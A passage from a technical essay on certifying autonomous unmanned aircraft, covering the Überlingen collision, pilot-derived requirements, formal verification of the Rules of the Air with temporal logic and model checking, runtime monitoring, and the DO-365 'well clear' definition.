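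Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and warns the crew of a possible collision. It first points out the other aircraft, and if the danger continues, it issues a "resolution advisory" to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

The BFU reconstructed the last minute from the recorders:

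- **50 seconds before the collision**, TCAS alerted both crews to traffic. The aircraft were about 10 nautical miles apart.
- **43 seconds before**, the controller noticed the conflict and began instructing the Tupolev to descend quickly.
- **36 seconds before**, just as he finished and the Tupolev's pilot pushed the controls forward, TCAS issued "climb" to the Tupolev and "descend" to the Boeing. The Boeing's crew complied.
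- **33 seconds before**, the Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS wanted a climb. The pilot in command replied: "He is guiding us down".
- **29 seconds before**, the controller repeated his instruction, and then gave the other aircraft's position as ahead and to the right. It was on the left, as the copilot pointed out.
- **13 seconds before**, the Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent to Zurich. The radio channel had been busy until then.
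- **8 seconds before**, TCAS issued "increase climb" to the Tupolev, which was still descending.

The aircraft collided at 34,890 ft, and all 71 people on board died.

In 2002, several courses of action for the Tupolev were defensible under the published rules and guidance. It had right of way under Annex 2, so it should have held its heading and speed, subject to the general duty to avert a collision. Russia's published national variation would have had it descend, because the other aircraft was on its left, although German rules took precedence in German airspace. European training guidance advised pilots to follow TCAS if a controller's instruction conflicted with it. The Tupolev's flight manual described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions and listed the response to a TCAS "climb" under recommendations to the crew, but it also prohibited any manoeuvre contrary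 to TCAS. The BFU named the crew's descent against TCAS as an immediate cause of the accident and listed incomplete and partly contradictory rules and procedures among the systemic causes.

ICAO has since settled this conflict by requiring pilots to follow the resolution advisory even when a controller's instruction contradicts it. Software could apply that priority very reliably, and at Überlingen it would probably have done better than the crew, whose qualifications and experience the investigators rated as high. The accident is therefore poor evidence that human judgement is indispensable, but much better evidence that "obey the controller" and "obey the warning system" are an incomplete specification until someone decides which takes priority.

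Even a ranking tends to have exceptions. For example, American guidance from 2001, which the investigators quote, excused a crew from following TCAS if doing so would endanger the flight, or if they could see the other aircraft and be sure of missing it.

An unmanned aircraft will have more sources of instruction than the Tupolev had. It might have to reconcile instructions from a controller, a collision warning, a terrain warning, a remote pilot, a geofence and a lost-link procedure. Six sources make 15 pairs, and the certifier should expect the manufacturer to state which source prevails in each. The harder cases are those where the source that normally prevails is wrong. The Tupolev's crew had a clue to such an error, because the controller placed the traffic on the right while their own display showed it on the left.

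### Deriving requirements from the human pilot

To find the missing requirements, Fisher and colleagues examine pilot licensing, the law and the cockpit itself. Their method has four parts.

For each thing a licensing examiner checks in a pilot, the certifier looks for an equivalent check on the software, but the same test often won't work. A written exam works for people because nobody can memorise everything, so candidates have to reason about the subject. Software could store every answer without being able to use any of them, so the certifier should instead test it in scenarios where it must apply the knowledge, such as reading a notice about a closed runway and changing its plan. Simulation can test physical skills, such as the fine adjustments needed to land. Examiners may also check that a candidate understands which rules matter most. The certifier can verify the software's priorities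 directly if the program represents them explicitly, and otherwise must use scenarios again.

Pilot licensing assumes some human traits without testing for them. Examiners take it for granted that candidates know passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, and that they want to stay alive and don't want to hurt anyone. Pilots can also feel an odd vibration, and may recognise a sound as bad without having heard it before. The software has none of these traits unless someone provides them. However, the certifier can ignore some human problems, such as aggression or an ego that can't take criticism.

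This part, **what the law requires and when it is right to depart from it**, covers the permission clauses above. The certifier asks which rules are absolute, which can be overridden, how the aircraft would detect that a departure is justified, and what it should then do. Fisher and colleagues suggest assigning weights to bad outcomes. An aircraft that has to come down on either a pile of rubbish or the car parked next to it should come down on the rubbish, and harming a person should weigh more than any amount of property damage.

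Designers build cockpit controls for human hands and reaction times, and they expect the pilot to have common sense. No requirement obliges a pilot to keep checking that the aircraft has both wings, because a pilot would notice if one came off. Software might register only the resulting instability and keep choosing manoeuvres that need two wings. In a case that Fisher and colleagues cite, an engine exploded and set off many seemingly unrelated alerts, but the pilot worked out what had happened and landed safely. Whether a manufacturer lets the software use the existing controls, adds a separate interface for it, or replaces the interface altogether, someone has to find out what information the pilot used to get without instruments.

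Ice on the wing of the four-tonne cargo Caravan shows how the parts fit together. Licensing examiners test whether the pilot knows where ice forms and what it does to an aircraft. They assume that the pilot will glance at the wing struts from time to time and notice if the controls feel sluggish. The law sets a minimum height and requires a clearance to change level, and either rule may prevent the pilot from descending to warmer air. The pilot may first discover the ice by looking through the cockpit window. A manufacturer who considered only the licensing syllabus might produce software that contains detailed information about ice but has no means of detecting it.

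The method also needs negative requirements, which are things the aircraft must never do that are too obvious to tell a person. It must also include some measure of useful work. Fisher and colleagues point out that an automated air traffic control system could prevent conflicts by grounding every aircraft. Similarly, a cargo aircraft could have an excellent safety record if it flew only in perfect weather.

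The method's weak point is that no one can show that the list is complete. The method is a set of prompts, and a team can answer all of them and still miss an assumption that none of its members has ever had to put into words. Asking more people helps. Webster and colleagues, for example, drew 15 airmanship requirements from interviews with experts. Accident and incident reports also help, because they record cases where something everyone took for granted turned out to matter.

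The University of Maryland thesis *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* attempted part of this work. It broke down the steps that qualified pilots take into basic requirements, wrote these as a formal specification, and separately analysed flight tests of an autonomous system doing a pilot's task. The system completed the task under controlled conditions but failed under conditions that nobody had anticipated, where a pilot would have used judgement. Huan Xu, who supervised the thesis, reported much the same result for helicopter landings in a talk at KAUST, a Saudi university, and concluded that certification must include some evaluation of atypical conditions.

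The thesis also describes how the US Navy handles such conditions with human pilots. A commanding officer who designates a pilot as fully qualified is trusting that pilot's decisions when things go wrong. For some of the most important duties, then, there may never have been a test that could be copied for unmanned aircraft.

### The competencies that ICAO and EASA assess

Aviation authorities have their own lists of what a good airline pilot can do. ICAO's has eight competencies:

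- applying procedures and complying with regulations
- communication
- managing the flight path with automation
- managing the flight path by hand
- leadership and teamwork
- problem solving and decision making
- situation awareness and the management of information
- workload management

EASA's list is very similar but adds the application of knowledge. Instructors assess each competency by watching for specific behaviours in the simulator or on a flight.

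Obeying the Rules of the Air falls mainly under the first item, which also covers every checklist and company procedure. The other items are a useful check on the four-part method, because a set of requirements with nothing on communication, for example, is plainly incomplete.

They can't serve as a specification on their own, though. Instructors use their own judgement to decide whether a decision was good, and the people they assess already have the untested traits. Some items also need adapting for an aircraft with no crew, which has nobody to lead but still has to coordinate with controllers and ground staff. Workload can be a problem for software too. Webster and colleagues had their decision-making program query its subsystems one at a time, partly so that the subsystems would not flood it with information.

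### How much pilots contribute

This would matter less if pilots seldom needed their judgement. The best figures on how often they do are in the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013). The working group, which included the FAA, manufacturers, airlines, researchers and a pilots' union, studied how airline crews use automated systems. It had data from trained observers in the cockpit on 9,155 normal flights around the world. It also reviewed 734 incident reports, 26 accidents and 20 "major incidents", which were serious enough for a formal investigation but did not meet the definition of an accident.

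The observers recorded an aircraft malfunction as a threat on 20% of the normal flights (roughly 1,800) and adverse weather on almost 60%. Only one flight in ten went entirely as the crew had planned it and entered it into the flight computer. Malfunctions featured in over half of the major incidents but only 15% of the accidents. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group concluded that pilots frequently reduce risk and that the aviation system is designed to rely on this.

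Checklists cover most malfunctions, and a computer can follow a checklist. The working group was more concerned about failures that have no checklist or that require several at once. Some of the people it interviewed thought these were becoming more common as aircraft systems grew more integrated. One example is the British Airways Boeing 777 that lost thrust from both engines at low height on its approach to Heathrow in 2008. Nothing like it had happened before, but the crew kept the aircraft under control until it hit the ground with its wings level.

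Many of the malfunctions behind the 20% figure were probably minor, because a "threat" is anything that adds complexity and could reduce safety margins. The observations also don't show what would have happened without a pilot. But if even one in a hundred of these malfunctions would have ended badly, that would be one flight in 500, which no airline authority would accept. The 20% figure does not transfer directly to unmanned aircraft, which may be simpler than airliners and break down in fewer ways, or cheaper and break down more often.

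### The accidents that pilots cause

The findings of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group can also be cited in favor of removing the pilot. Over 60% of the accident reports it reviewed identified a manual handling error, such as a wrong response to a stall or a failure to take proper control after the autopilot disconnected, which is about four times the share that involved a malfunction. The group also found that pilots sometimes rely too much on automation, make mistakes when entering data, and depart from standard procedures.

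Its figures show that crews abandoned the approach and went around in only 3% of unstable approaches, such as those flown too fast or too high, although airline procedures generally call for them to do so. The other 97% landed safely, but about one in ten of all the unstable approaches ended in a landing outside some limit, such as slightly too far along the runway. Of the few crews who went around, 98% exceeded some limit while doing it. Software would presumably follow the procedure much more often and fly it more accurately.

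A certifier should give credit for these advantages, but the accident figures can't settle the argument, because they leave out the malfunctions that crews handled well. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group itself complained that hardly any data source records what pilots do right. Nobody knows how many accidents the software would have had on the same flights, which is what a certifier would most like to know.

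Many of the handling errors also occurred around handovers. In the accidents, they tended to occur alongside difficulty in flying by hand after a period of automated control. Software that never hands over control would avoid this problem. The problem would remain, and might get worse, if an aircraft flew itself for hours and then handed control to a remote pilot in a crisis, because the remote pilot can't feel what the aircraft is doing.

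Any safety comparison between software and a pilot has to take each duty separately, because the software may be better at flying an approach but worse at noticing that something is odd. An overall average would hide both differences.

### Eight duties and how to assure them

| Duty | How authorities and operators assure it in a human | What would assure it in software | What current tests leave open |
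|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the flight and revise the plan | Written exams, flight tests, supervised experience | Scenarios with real forecasts and notices that force a change of plan | Information that matters in a way nobody foresaw |
| Control the aircraft | Flight tests, regular simulator checks | Analysis, simulation and flight tests | Damage that changes how the aircraft flies |
| Keep clear of other aircraft | Eyesight tests, lookout during training, right-of-way rules | Sensor tests, simulated encounters, proof of the avoidance rules | When to give up right of way to an aircraft that behaves strangely |
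| Follow clearances and talk to controllers | Radio and language tests, flight tests | Proof that it obeys clearances, trials with working controllers | Ambiguous or mistaken instructions, and explaining a departure from a clearance |
| Choose between conflicting instructions | Rules of priority, simulator training | A stated priority for every pair of sources, and proof that the software applies it | Conflicts that nobody ranked, or a wrong instruction from the source that normally prevails |
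| Manage malfunctions | Checklists, simulator checks on known failures | Deliberately introduced faults, alone and in combination | Failures with no procedure, or with no sensor to reveal them |
| Notice that something is wrong | Mostly assumed, apart from medical checks | Extra sensors, and tests with faults the developers did not know about | A kind of abnormality that nobody thought to include |
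| Depart from a rule when safety requires it | Trust in the pilot's judgement, with reports and investigation afterwards | Proof of explicit priorities, or scenarios judged by experienced pilots | Recognising an unlisted situation that justifies a departure |

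## Verifying that the aircraft follows the Rules of the Air

For some of the pilot's duties, a certifier can ask for proof as well as test results. A computer can prove that a program follows a rule if both are written in a form it can analyse. The fullest worked example for aircraft comes from researchers at the University of Liverpool and Daresbury Laboratory. *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Webster, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) checks a small decision-making program against three British rules. By 2014, Webster and colleagues had checked a larger program against 23 properties, 15 of them drawn from interviews about airmanship. The aircraft was a virtual prototype, flown only in simulation.

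### Beliefs, goals and plans

The program, called the Executive, makes decisions that a pilot in command would make, such as when to taxi, what to ask air traffic control and whether to divert. It sends orders such as "turn to 210°" to a flight control system rather than moving the control surfaces itself. It gets its routes from a separate planner and information from subsystems for fuel, navigation, radio and detecting other aircraft.

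The researchers wrote the Executive in Gwendolen, a programming language for "rational agents". Such an agent has beliefs, which are database entries that mostly come from sensors. It also has goals, such as completing the mission, and plans for reaching them. The researchers stress that these terms are metaphors, but an engineer can use them to look up the reasons for a bad choice.

Each plan consists of a triggering event, a condition (the "guard") and a series of deeds. The plan for an oncoming aircraft, which Webster, Cameron and colleagues print in *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation*, runs roughly like this:

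- Event: the Executive acquires the belief that an aircraft is approaching head-on.
- Guard: it believes that it is in some phase of flight, X, such as "cruise".
- Deeds: it deletes the alert, stores X, adopts the belief that it is now in the "emergency avoid" phase, and informs the flight control system.

Another plan restores phase X when the danger has passed.

### Translating a rule into a formula

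The researchers wrote their properties in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. They extended it with an operator for belief.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □ p | Always: p is true now and at every later moment |
| ◇ p | Eventually: p is true now or at some later moment |
| p → q | If p is true, then q is true |
| ¬ p | p is not true |
| B p | The Executive believes p |

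The head-on rule requires two aircraft that approach each other head-on, with a danger of collision, to alter course to the right. In 2011 the formula was:

□ ( B objectIsApproaching → B direction(right) )

Reading from the left: at every moment (□), if the Executive believes (B) that an object is approaching, then (→) it also believes (B) that its own direction is to the right. The 2014 version is different:

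□ ( B intruderAircraft → ◇ B flightPhase(emergencyAvoid) )

Whenever the Executive believes that an intruder is on a collision course, it will believe, either then or later (◇), that it is in the "emergency avoid" phase.

The property omits the word "right" from the rule. The researchers justify this by the design of the aircraft, in which the change of phase makes the planner calculate a route that turns right around the intruder. But the proof then assumes the direction of the turn, which is most of what the rule prescribes, so the property would still hold if a bug made the planner turn left.

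The new formula also sets no deadline, because "eventually" allows any delay. A program that waited a minute before reacting would satisfy it. The two airliners over Überlingen were closing at a speed that covers 20,000 ft in about 17 seconds. The researchers recognise the general problem and give the example of a rule that an aircraft must leave the landing area as soon as possible after landing. They suggest logics with time limits, in which ◇≤5 p means that p becomes true within five seconds.

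The taxi-clearance rule survives translation much better:

□ ( B taxying → B taxiClearanceGiven )

At every moment, if the Executive believes that it is taxiing, it also believes that it has clearance to taxi. The formula has no ◇ because permission must already exist. Two more formulas with the same structure cover lining up on the runway and taking off. This works because permission is either granted or not, so there are no terms like "danger" or "hazard" to define.

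Even so, the formula is easy to get wrong. *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, an early technical report by Webster, Fisher and colleagues, prints it with a stray ¬ before the second B, which would require the aircraft to believe that it lacks clearance whenever it taxis. A program that taxied with clearance would fail that check, so this is presumably a printing error. A certifier should still read the formula that the computer checked rather than rely on the English sentence beside it.

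### Searching every branch

A model checker searches every state that a program can reach by following each branch whenever more than one thing could happen next. It stops if it finds a state that violates the formula, and prints the steps that led there. If it exhausts the branches without finding a violation, the formula holds for that program in that model of its surroundings.

The model of the surroundings can be very simple. In the 2011 study, the sensor and navigation systems sent alerts at arbitrary moments, without using a map or aircraft positions, so the checker could try the alerts in every order. But the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and 20 independent yes-or-no inputs have about a million combinations.

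The researchers tried two checkers. The long-established SPIN verified each rule in milliseconds, but it worked on a simplified model of the software, so someone would also have to show that the real software matched the model. Agent JPF, which builds on a NASA tool for checking Java programs, took minutes or hours on a Gwendolen program with 44 plans, but it runs the program itself, so the aircraft can use the same code that was checked.

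The researchers planted an ordinary programming mistake to see whether the method would catch it. British rules require left turns near an aerodrome unless the pilot is told otherwise, which can conflict with turning right to avoid an oncoming aircraft. The program normally dealt with the oncoming aircraft first. When the researchers removed that priority, the program began turning right and then turned left to navigate, and Agent JPF reported that the head-on property had failed. The priority was the researchers' decision. In the version for SPIN, they made the aerodrome rule apply only when no object was approaching.

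The researchers also tried a program that deliberately breaks the head-on rule. If the other aircraft drops its left wing, a sensible pilot expects it to turn left and also turns left, because turning right would lead towards it. This program would have violated the original formula, so the researchers replaced it with separate formulas for when the other aircraft intends to turn right, intends to turn left, or has an unknown intention. The program satisfied all three. This is a good way to handle a known exception, but the researchers first decided what the aircraft should do and then adjusted the formula to allow it. The proof is not evidence for their judgement that a dropped wing reliably indicates a turn.

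Lawful exceptions are also a problem for self-driving cars. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of work on road traffic law, describes early attempts to use deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. In this logic, a driver may sometimes break a rule with justification. It could also represent the clauses that let a pilot depart from the Rules of the Air, but someone would still have to list the justifications.

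This kind of proof depends on a program made of explicit plans, and is much harder to obtain if a neural network makes the decisions. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, recommends "symbolic" methods, such as explicit plans, for high-level decisions in safety-critical systems, and would limit neural networks to tasks that suit them better, such as recognising objects.

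### The 23 properties

| Requirement | Number | What the checker verified |
|---|---|---|
| **Rules of the Air** | **8** | |
| Turn right when head-on; take all possible measures to avoid a collision; do not fly dangerously close | 3 | A belief in an intruder eventually leads to "emergency avoid" |
| Taxi only with permission | 1 | The Executive believes it has clearance whenever it taxis, lines up or takes off |
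| Keep 500 ft from people and objects; keep 1,000 ft above obstacles over towns | 2 | In flight, a sensor alert eventually leads to "emergency avoid" |
| Without radio contact, do not leave for certain aerodromes in poor weather | 1 | The aircraft stays on the ramp |
| Keep 500 ft away, now with distances in the model | 1 | The Executive never believes it is closer than 500 ft |
| **Airmanship** | **15** | |
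| Pay attention to air traffic control, other aircraft, surroundings, fuel, position, route and the aircraft's condition | 7 | The Executive keeps polling the subsystem concerned |
| Check the fuel before taxiing, cruising and approaching | 3 | It has a belief about the fuel level when it orders the route |
| Change the route when airspace closes | 2 | A notice of closure eventually leads to a diversion |
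| Pursue the mission until it is complete, then stop | 2 | The goal lasts until completion and then disappears |
| Discard old fuel readings | 1 | The Executive eventually deletes every fuel belief |

The researchers combined the first three rules into one formula because the Executive has only one response to an intruder, so "all possible measures" amounts to that response. This is fair for their design, but oddly, it means that the fewer ways an aircraft has of avoiding a collision, the less it has to do to satisfy the rule. An aircraft that could also climb, slow down or warn the other pilot would need a more demanding formula.

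The weather formula is stricter than the regulation. The regulation only forbids the aircraft to start a flight while the forecast is too bad, but the formula requires the aircraft to stay on the ramp permanently if there is ever such a forecast while it is there. A pilot who waited for the fog to clear and then left would therefore violate the formula while complying with the regulation.

The airmanship formulas are weaker than the requirements behind them. "Pay attention to instructions from air traffic control" became:

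□ ◇ B polled(atc)

One property requires that, at every moment, there is a later moment at which the Executive believes it has asked the radio subsystem for messages. A program could collect the message "hold short of the runway", discard it, carry on, and still satisfy this property. Human crews can make a similar mistake. *World2Rules Learns Patterns of Unsafe Aircraft Behavior and Explains Potential Risks* (Lindahl, 2026) describes an Air Canada crew at New York's JFK Airport who acknowledged an instruction to wait before crossing a runway but kept moving. Evidence that the Executive pays attention to radio messages must therefore include what the aircraft does after receiving them.

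The property on pursuing the mission doesn't let the Executive give up a mission that has become impossible. The researchers say it might be preferable to allow this. A human pilot who could never abandon the plan would show poor airmanship.

Writing airmanship as formulas turns it into more rules. A program that satisfies the 15 properties checks its fuel and reroutes around closed airspace. These habits are useful, and pilots are trained in many like them. But the proof covers only the habits that the experts mentioned and the researchers were able to write as formulas. It doesn't show how the program would behave in a situation missing from the list, which is where a pilot would need airmanship most.

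Linear temporal logic can't express some good piloting habits, because it describes what happens on every path a program takes, not what the program could still do. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that must always be able to reach a certain place. Keeping a suitable landing site within reach throughout a flight is a requirement of the same form. Computation tree logic, a related language with operators for "on some path" and "on every path", can express such requirements. Sogokon and colleagues regard requirements that refer to a pilot's level of skill as impossible to formalise at present.

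### The 500-foot test

In the simple model, a sensor either reports an intruder or doesn't, so the checker can't calculate how close the two aircraft come. To check the 500 ft rule using distances, the researchers cut the Executive down to the plans it needed for avoiding other aircraft, then gave the checker a physical model with headings, speeds and positions.

A single intruder flies straight at the unmanned aircraft, at the same constant altitude, and never gives way. When it comes within range of the sensor, the Executive orders a turn to the right. Once it is out of range again, the aircraft turns back. The property was:

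□ ¬ B separationUnsafe

The model adds the belief "separationUnsafe" exactly when the distance is below 500 ft, so in this model the belief always matches the fact. The checker ran the encounter for every detection range from 16,700 to 20,000 ft in steps of one metre, about 1,000 cases, and the property held each time.

The researchers then compared the model with a detailed flight simulator. With detection at 20,000 ft, the closest approach was 1,129 ft in the model but 820 ft in the simulator. The model made the encounter look safer than it was in the simulator, overestimating the closest approach by more than half the distance that the rule protects. This was partly because the model's aircraft changed heading instantly. When the researchers limited the turn to 0.83° per second, the rate they had measured in the simulator, the closest approach fell to 929 ft. They suspect that some of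 the remaining 109 ft difference is due to the time a real aircraft needs to roll into a turn. They repeated the check with the improved model, and the property still held at every range.

The choice of ranges matters too. In the first model, the closest approach at 16,700 ft was 944 ft, so at both ends it was about 5.6% of the detection range. If that ratio held at shorter ranges and the simulated aircraft still lost the same 309 ft of separation, it would pass within 500 ft of an intruder detected at less than about 14,300 ft, which is below the ranges that the researchers checked. Their sensor model was a placeholder, and they chose 16,700 ft because it is about 1,000 m below the maximum, not because of data from a real sensor.

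The test also kept the intruder's speed, heading and starting point fixed, so the result is closer to a very thorough test of one encounter than to a proof that the aircraft always keeps 500 ft away. The researchers suggest varying these three conditions next.

Making the model more realistic can reduce what the checker covers. When the model represents a sensor as a simple yes-or-no input, the checker tries both values and so examines every plan that an alert could trigger. In a physical model, it examines only the situations that the geometry produces, so if no intruder ever approaches head-on, it does not check the plans for that case. The researchers therefore recommend using several models at different levels of detail.

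### The fuel error that simulation missed

The best evidence for the method is a mistake that nobody planted. The researchers had flown the virtual aircraft in the simulator without noticing anything wrong with its fuel readings. They then checked that the Executive always deletes an old reading eventually:

□ ( B fuel(level) → ◇ ¬ B fuel(level) )

After 5 minutes and 41 seconds, Agent JPF reported a violation. A more detailed run showed the aircraft parked at Sumburgh airport at the end of its mission, still holding a belief that it had 200 litres of fuel. The Executive received a fuel reading at three points in the mission but deleted it at only two. It could therefore hold two contradictory beliefs about fuel, use the wrong one, and approve a route that the aircraft didn't have enough fuel to fly.

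The researchers added the missing deletion to one plan and ran the check again. This time it took 1 hour, 58 minutes and 46 seconds, because the checker can stop as soon as it finds a violation but must search every branch to show that there are none.

Simulation had missed the error because the virtual aircraft always carried plenty of fuel. A test flight with nearly empty tanks might have revealed it, but someone would have had to think of that flight. The checker could find the error without anyone specifying the flight, but someone still had to write a formula to check whether the program deleted old readings. Without that formula, the other properties could all have held with the error in place. A regulator would also need evidence that the checker is reliable before accepting its results.

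### Beliefs and facts

Most of these formulas relate the Executive's beliefs to one another, and the proofs assume that the sensors are accurate. Without that assumption, an aircraft with no working sensors would satisfy the head-on formula, because its Executive would never believe there was an intruder, and in logic an if-then statement is true whenever its condition is false.

In their 2011 technical report, Webster and colleagues used PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, to test the effect of an imperfect sensor. They assumed that the sensor correctly identified an oncoming aircraft 95% of the time. The probability that the unmanned aircraft always took avoiding action when it should fell to 86.7%. This is lower than 95% probably because a flight can include several encounters, and a single miss is enough to violate an "always" property. They left out false alarms, which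 they considered less of a problem for this rule.

A sensor that misses one aircraft in 20 falls far short of certification standards, and no improvement in the decision-making program would make up for it. The certifier therefore needs separate evidence about the sensors, as well as about the planner and the flight control system, which the researchers also assumed to work. More generally, Sogokon and colleagues point out that the approach depends on the formula meaning the same as the rule and the model behaving like the aircraft.

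### Proving a rule for every encounter

Two aircraft can meet in infinitely many ways, so no checker can try them one by one. A theorem prover covers them all at once by algebra. A person writes the definitions and guides the argument, and the computer checks every step. Carreño, Moscato and colleagues did this for the American rules in *Interpretation and Formalization of the Right-of-Way Rules*, using a prover called PVS.

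They describe each aircraft by its position and velocity on a flat map. If s is the position of one aircraft relative to the other and v is its relative velocity, the two will be closest at time

t = −(s · v) / (v · v)

and the distance between them will then be the length of s + tv. Two aircraft are "head-on, or nearly so" if each is ahead of the other, they would pass within some distance δ, and their tracks differ by 180° give or take some angle θ. If the angle is outside that range but the other conditions hold, they are converging. The aircraft on the other's right then has right of way, as long as neither has crossed the other's path.

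Carreño and colleagues proved that in the formal version of the rules, two aircraft never both have right of way, whatever their positions, velocities and thresholds. The text of the regulation doesn't guarantee this, because once one aircraft has crossed the other's path, each can be on the other's right. A literal reading would then give both right of way, while the formal version gives it to neither.

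The proof depends on this reading of the rule, and others have read it differently. An earlier formalisation, also used to prove safety properties, treated aircraft as converging whenever the distance between them was shrinking, even if they would pass 1,000 nautical miles apart. It counted them as head-on only if they were perfectly aligned. Carreño and colleagues consulted aviation experts and rejected both definitions. A certifier could therefore receive two sound proofs about the same paragraph of law that require different manoeuvres from the same aircraft.

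The thresholds δ and θ still have no agreed values. Suppose the tracks of two approaching aircraft differ by 172°. If θ is 10°, they are head-on and both must turn right, but if θ is 5°, only one has to give way. The miss distance δ could cause more trouble if each manufacturer chose its own, because the aircraft on the left might calculate that there was no conflict while the one on the right held its course for the other to give way. Regulators should probably set both thresholds for all manufacturers.

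This work shows that the rule is consistent but doesn't verify any aircraft's software. A manufacturer could use the theorem prover to settle what the rule requires and a model checker to see whether the program complies.

### Checking compliance in flight

Runtime monitoring checks the formulas against what actually happens, so it doesn't require a model of the world. The monitor receives a stream of time-stamped events and reports a violation when it occurs. In *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control*, Luvini, Longo and colleagues (2026) apply it to controllers' radio instructions. They describe their work as the first to express the obligations of controllers and pilots in temporal logic. This claim seems too strong for pilots, since the Liverpool group had expressed their obligations for taxi clearance this way 15 years earlier, but the new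 formulas are much better suited to real operations.

Many of them have deadlines. In the notation used above, a typical one has the form

□ ( instruction → ◇≤d response )

where d is a number of seconds. In one example, a controller tells a flight to descend, the crew repeats the instruction 8 seconds later, and radar data show the aircraft descending after 20 seconds. The monitor can check the reply and the descent separately, so acknowledging an instruction doesn't count as obeying it.

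The formulas also specify which aircraft and runway a clearance is for. In 2006 the crew of Comair flight 5191 had clearance to taxi to runway 22 at Lexington, Kentucky, but took off from the shorter, unlit runway 26. The aircraft overran the runway and 49 of the 50 people on board died. The Liverpool formula checks only whether the aircraft has clearance, so it could have missed this error. When Luvini and colleagues reconstructed the accident from the official report, their monitor detected the deviation before the impact. It did the same for Überlingen, where it had to track the order of events because a collision warning overrides a controller's instruction only while the warning is active.

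On real traffic, the complete system achieved an F1 score of 0.85 against violations that people had marked independently. F1 penalises both misses and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. In 1,495 artificial situations, the formulas gave the expected answer every time. This suggests that most errors on real traffic arise when the system turns radio speech and radar data into events, rather than in the formulas. An unmanned aircraft that receives clearances by voice would have the same difficulty.

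A monitor reports a violation only once it has begun, so it is useful during a flight only if the aircraft still has time to respond and a safe way to do so. If the aircraft violates a taxi clearance, it may just need to stop. In a head-on encounter, an alarm when separation falls below 500 ft is too late, so the monitor needs a formula that fails earlier.

The monitor is also software that could contain mistakes. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) presents CopilotVerifier, a tool that checks whether a compiled monitor behaves as its specification requires. One of its case studies is a monitor for staying "well clear" of other aircraft, which calculates when two aircraft will be closest horizontally and when they will reach the same altitude. Manufacturers who want to know which requirements suit monitoring can consult Schirmer's (2025)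 doctoral thesis on monitoring unmanned aircraft, which describes how to turn aviation safety documents into monitors.

### Translating rules with language models

Someone still has to write the rules as formulas. The British Rules of the Air ran to about 15,000 words when the Liverpool group began, and a master's student there formalised 60 of the rules by hand. Language models could do this much faster. *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements* (2026) addresses the same task for engineering requirements, which are usually more regular than legislation.

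It is hard to know whether a translation is right. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), which uses a language model to convert drone instructions into formulas, describes existing translations as unstable because they change with the prompt and the context. They also generalise poorly to complex instructions that leave part of their meaning implicit, as aviation rules routinely do. The paper proposes letting the model help repair a formula, for example by relaxing a time limit, while a planner enforces the safety constraints that must not change. This is sensible for an instruction to deliver a parcel within ten minutes, but when the formula expresses a legal duty, a repair that makes it easier to satisfy may also cause the aircraft to break the law.

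A more cautious option is to write requirements in a restricted form of English. Luckcuck describes FRET, a tool that lets engineers do this and translates their structured sentences into temporal logic. A language model could propose the structured sentence, and a pilot or an aviation lawyer who doesn't read formulas could correct it.

World2Rules, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, doesn't use the written rules. Lindahl explains that it learns patterns of risky behaviour from airport operations and incident data, and gives warnings that people can understand. This could reveal pilots' unwritten habits and so help fill gaps in a list of airmanship requirements. But the patterns don't establish what pilots are obliged to do. Pilots may commonly do something that the law forbids, and a dangerous manoeuvre may be missing from the records because nobody has tried it yet.

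The certifier can test any formula, no matter who or what wrote it, on recorded flights for which experienced pilots and controllers have already marked the violations, much as Luvini and colleagues tested their monitor. If flights that these experts all consider legal violate the formula, or a flight that they consider reckless satisfies it, the formula is a bad translation of the rules, and a proof that the aircraft satisfies it is little evidence that the aircraft follows them.

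## Showing that the aircraft can detect and avoid others

An unmanned aircraft that correctly avoids every aircraft it detects can still hit one it has failed to detect. In a manned aircraft, the pilot guards against this mainly by looking out of the window, a duty American regulations call "see and avoid". The regulations forbid a pilot to pass over, under or ahead of an aircraft that has right of way unless "well clear" of it, but they give no distance, because pilots judge it by eye. An unmanned aircraft needs a specified distance, and its certifier needs a way to measure how often the aircraft fails to keep it.

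### Putting numbers on "well clear"

The main American detect and avoid standard for larger unmanned aircraft is DO-365, from RTCA, a body that writes standards for aviation equipment. The current edition is DO-365C, *Minimum Operational Performance Standards (MOPS) for Detect and Avoid (DAA) Systems* (RTCA, 2022). According to Unmanned Airspace, an FAA order that took effect in February 2026 adopts this edition, with one later set of changes, as the minimum standard for detect and avoid equipment. In June, the FAA (2026) listed the next edition, DO-365D, as still in progress.

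*Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay* (2025), a comparison of avoidance methods, gives the definition for aircraft en route that make their position known electronically. Two aircraft are no longer well clear when all of these conditions hold:

- If neither changed speed or direction, they would pass within 4,000 ft of each other horizontally.
- A measure of the time left, "modified tau", is 35 seconds or less.
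- They are within 450 ft of each other vertically.

The simplest measure of the time left is distance divided by closing speed, but it is misleading when two aircraft drift slowly together. If they are 4,500 ft apart and closing at 20 ft per second, it gives a comfortable 225 seconds, although a slight turn by either could bring them together much sooner. Modified tau allows for this:

modified tau = (r² − D²) / (r × c)

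Here r is the horizontal distance, c is the closing speed and D is 4,000 ft. The formula gives 47 seconds for the drifting aircraft. The value counts as zero when the horizontal distance is within 4,000 ft.

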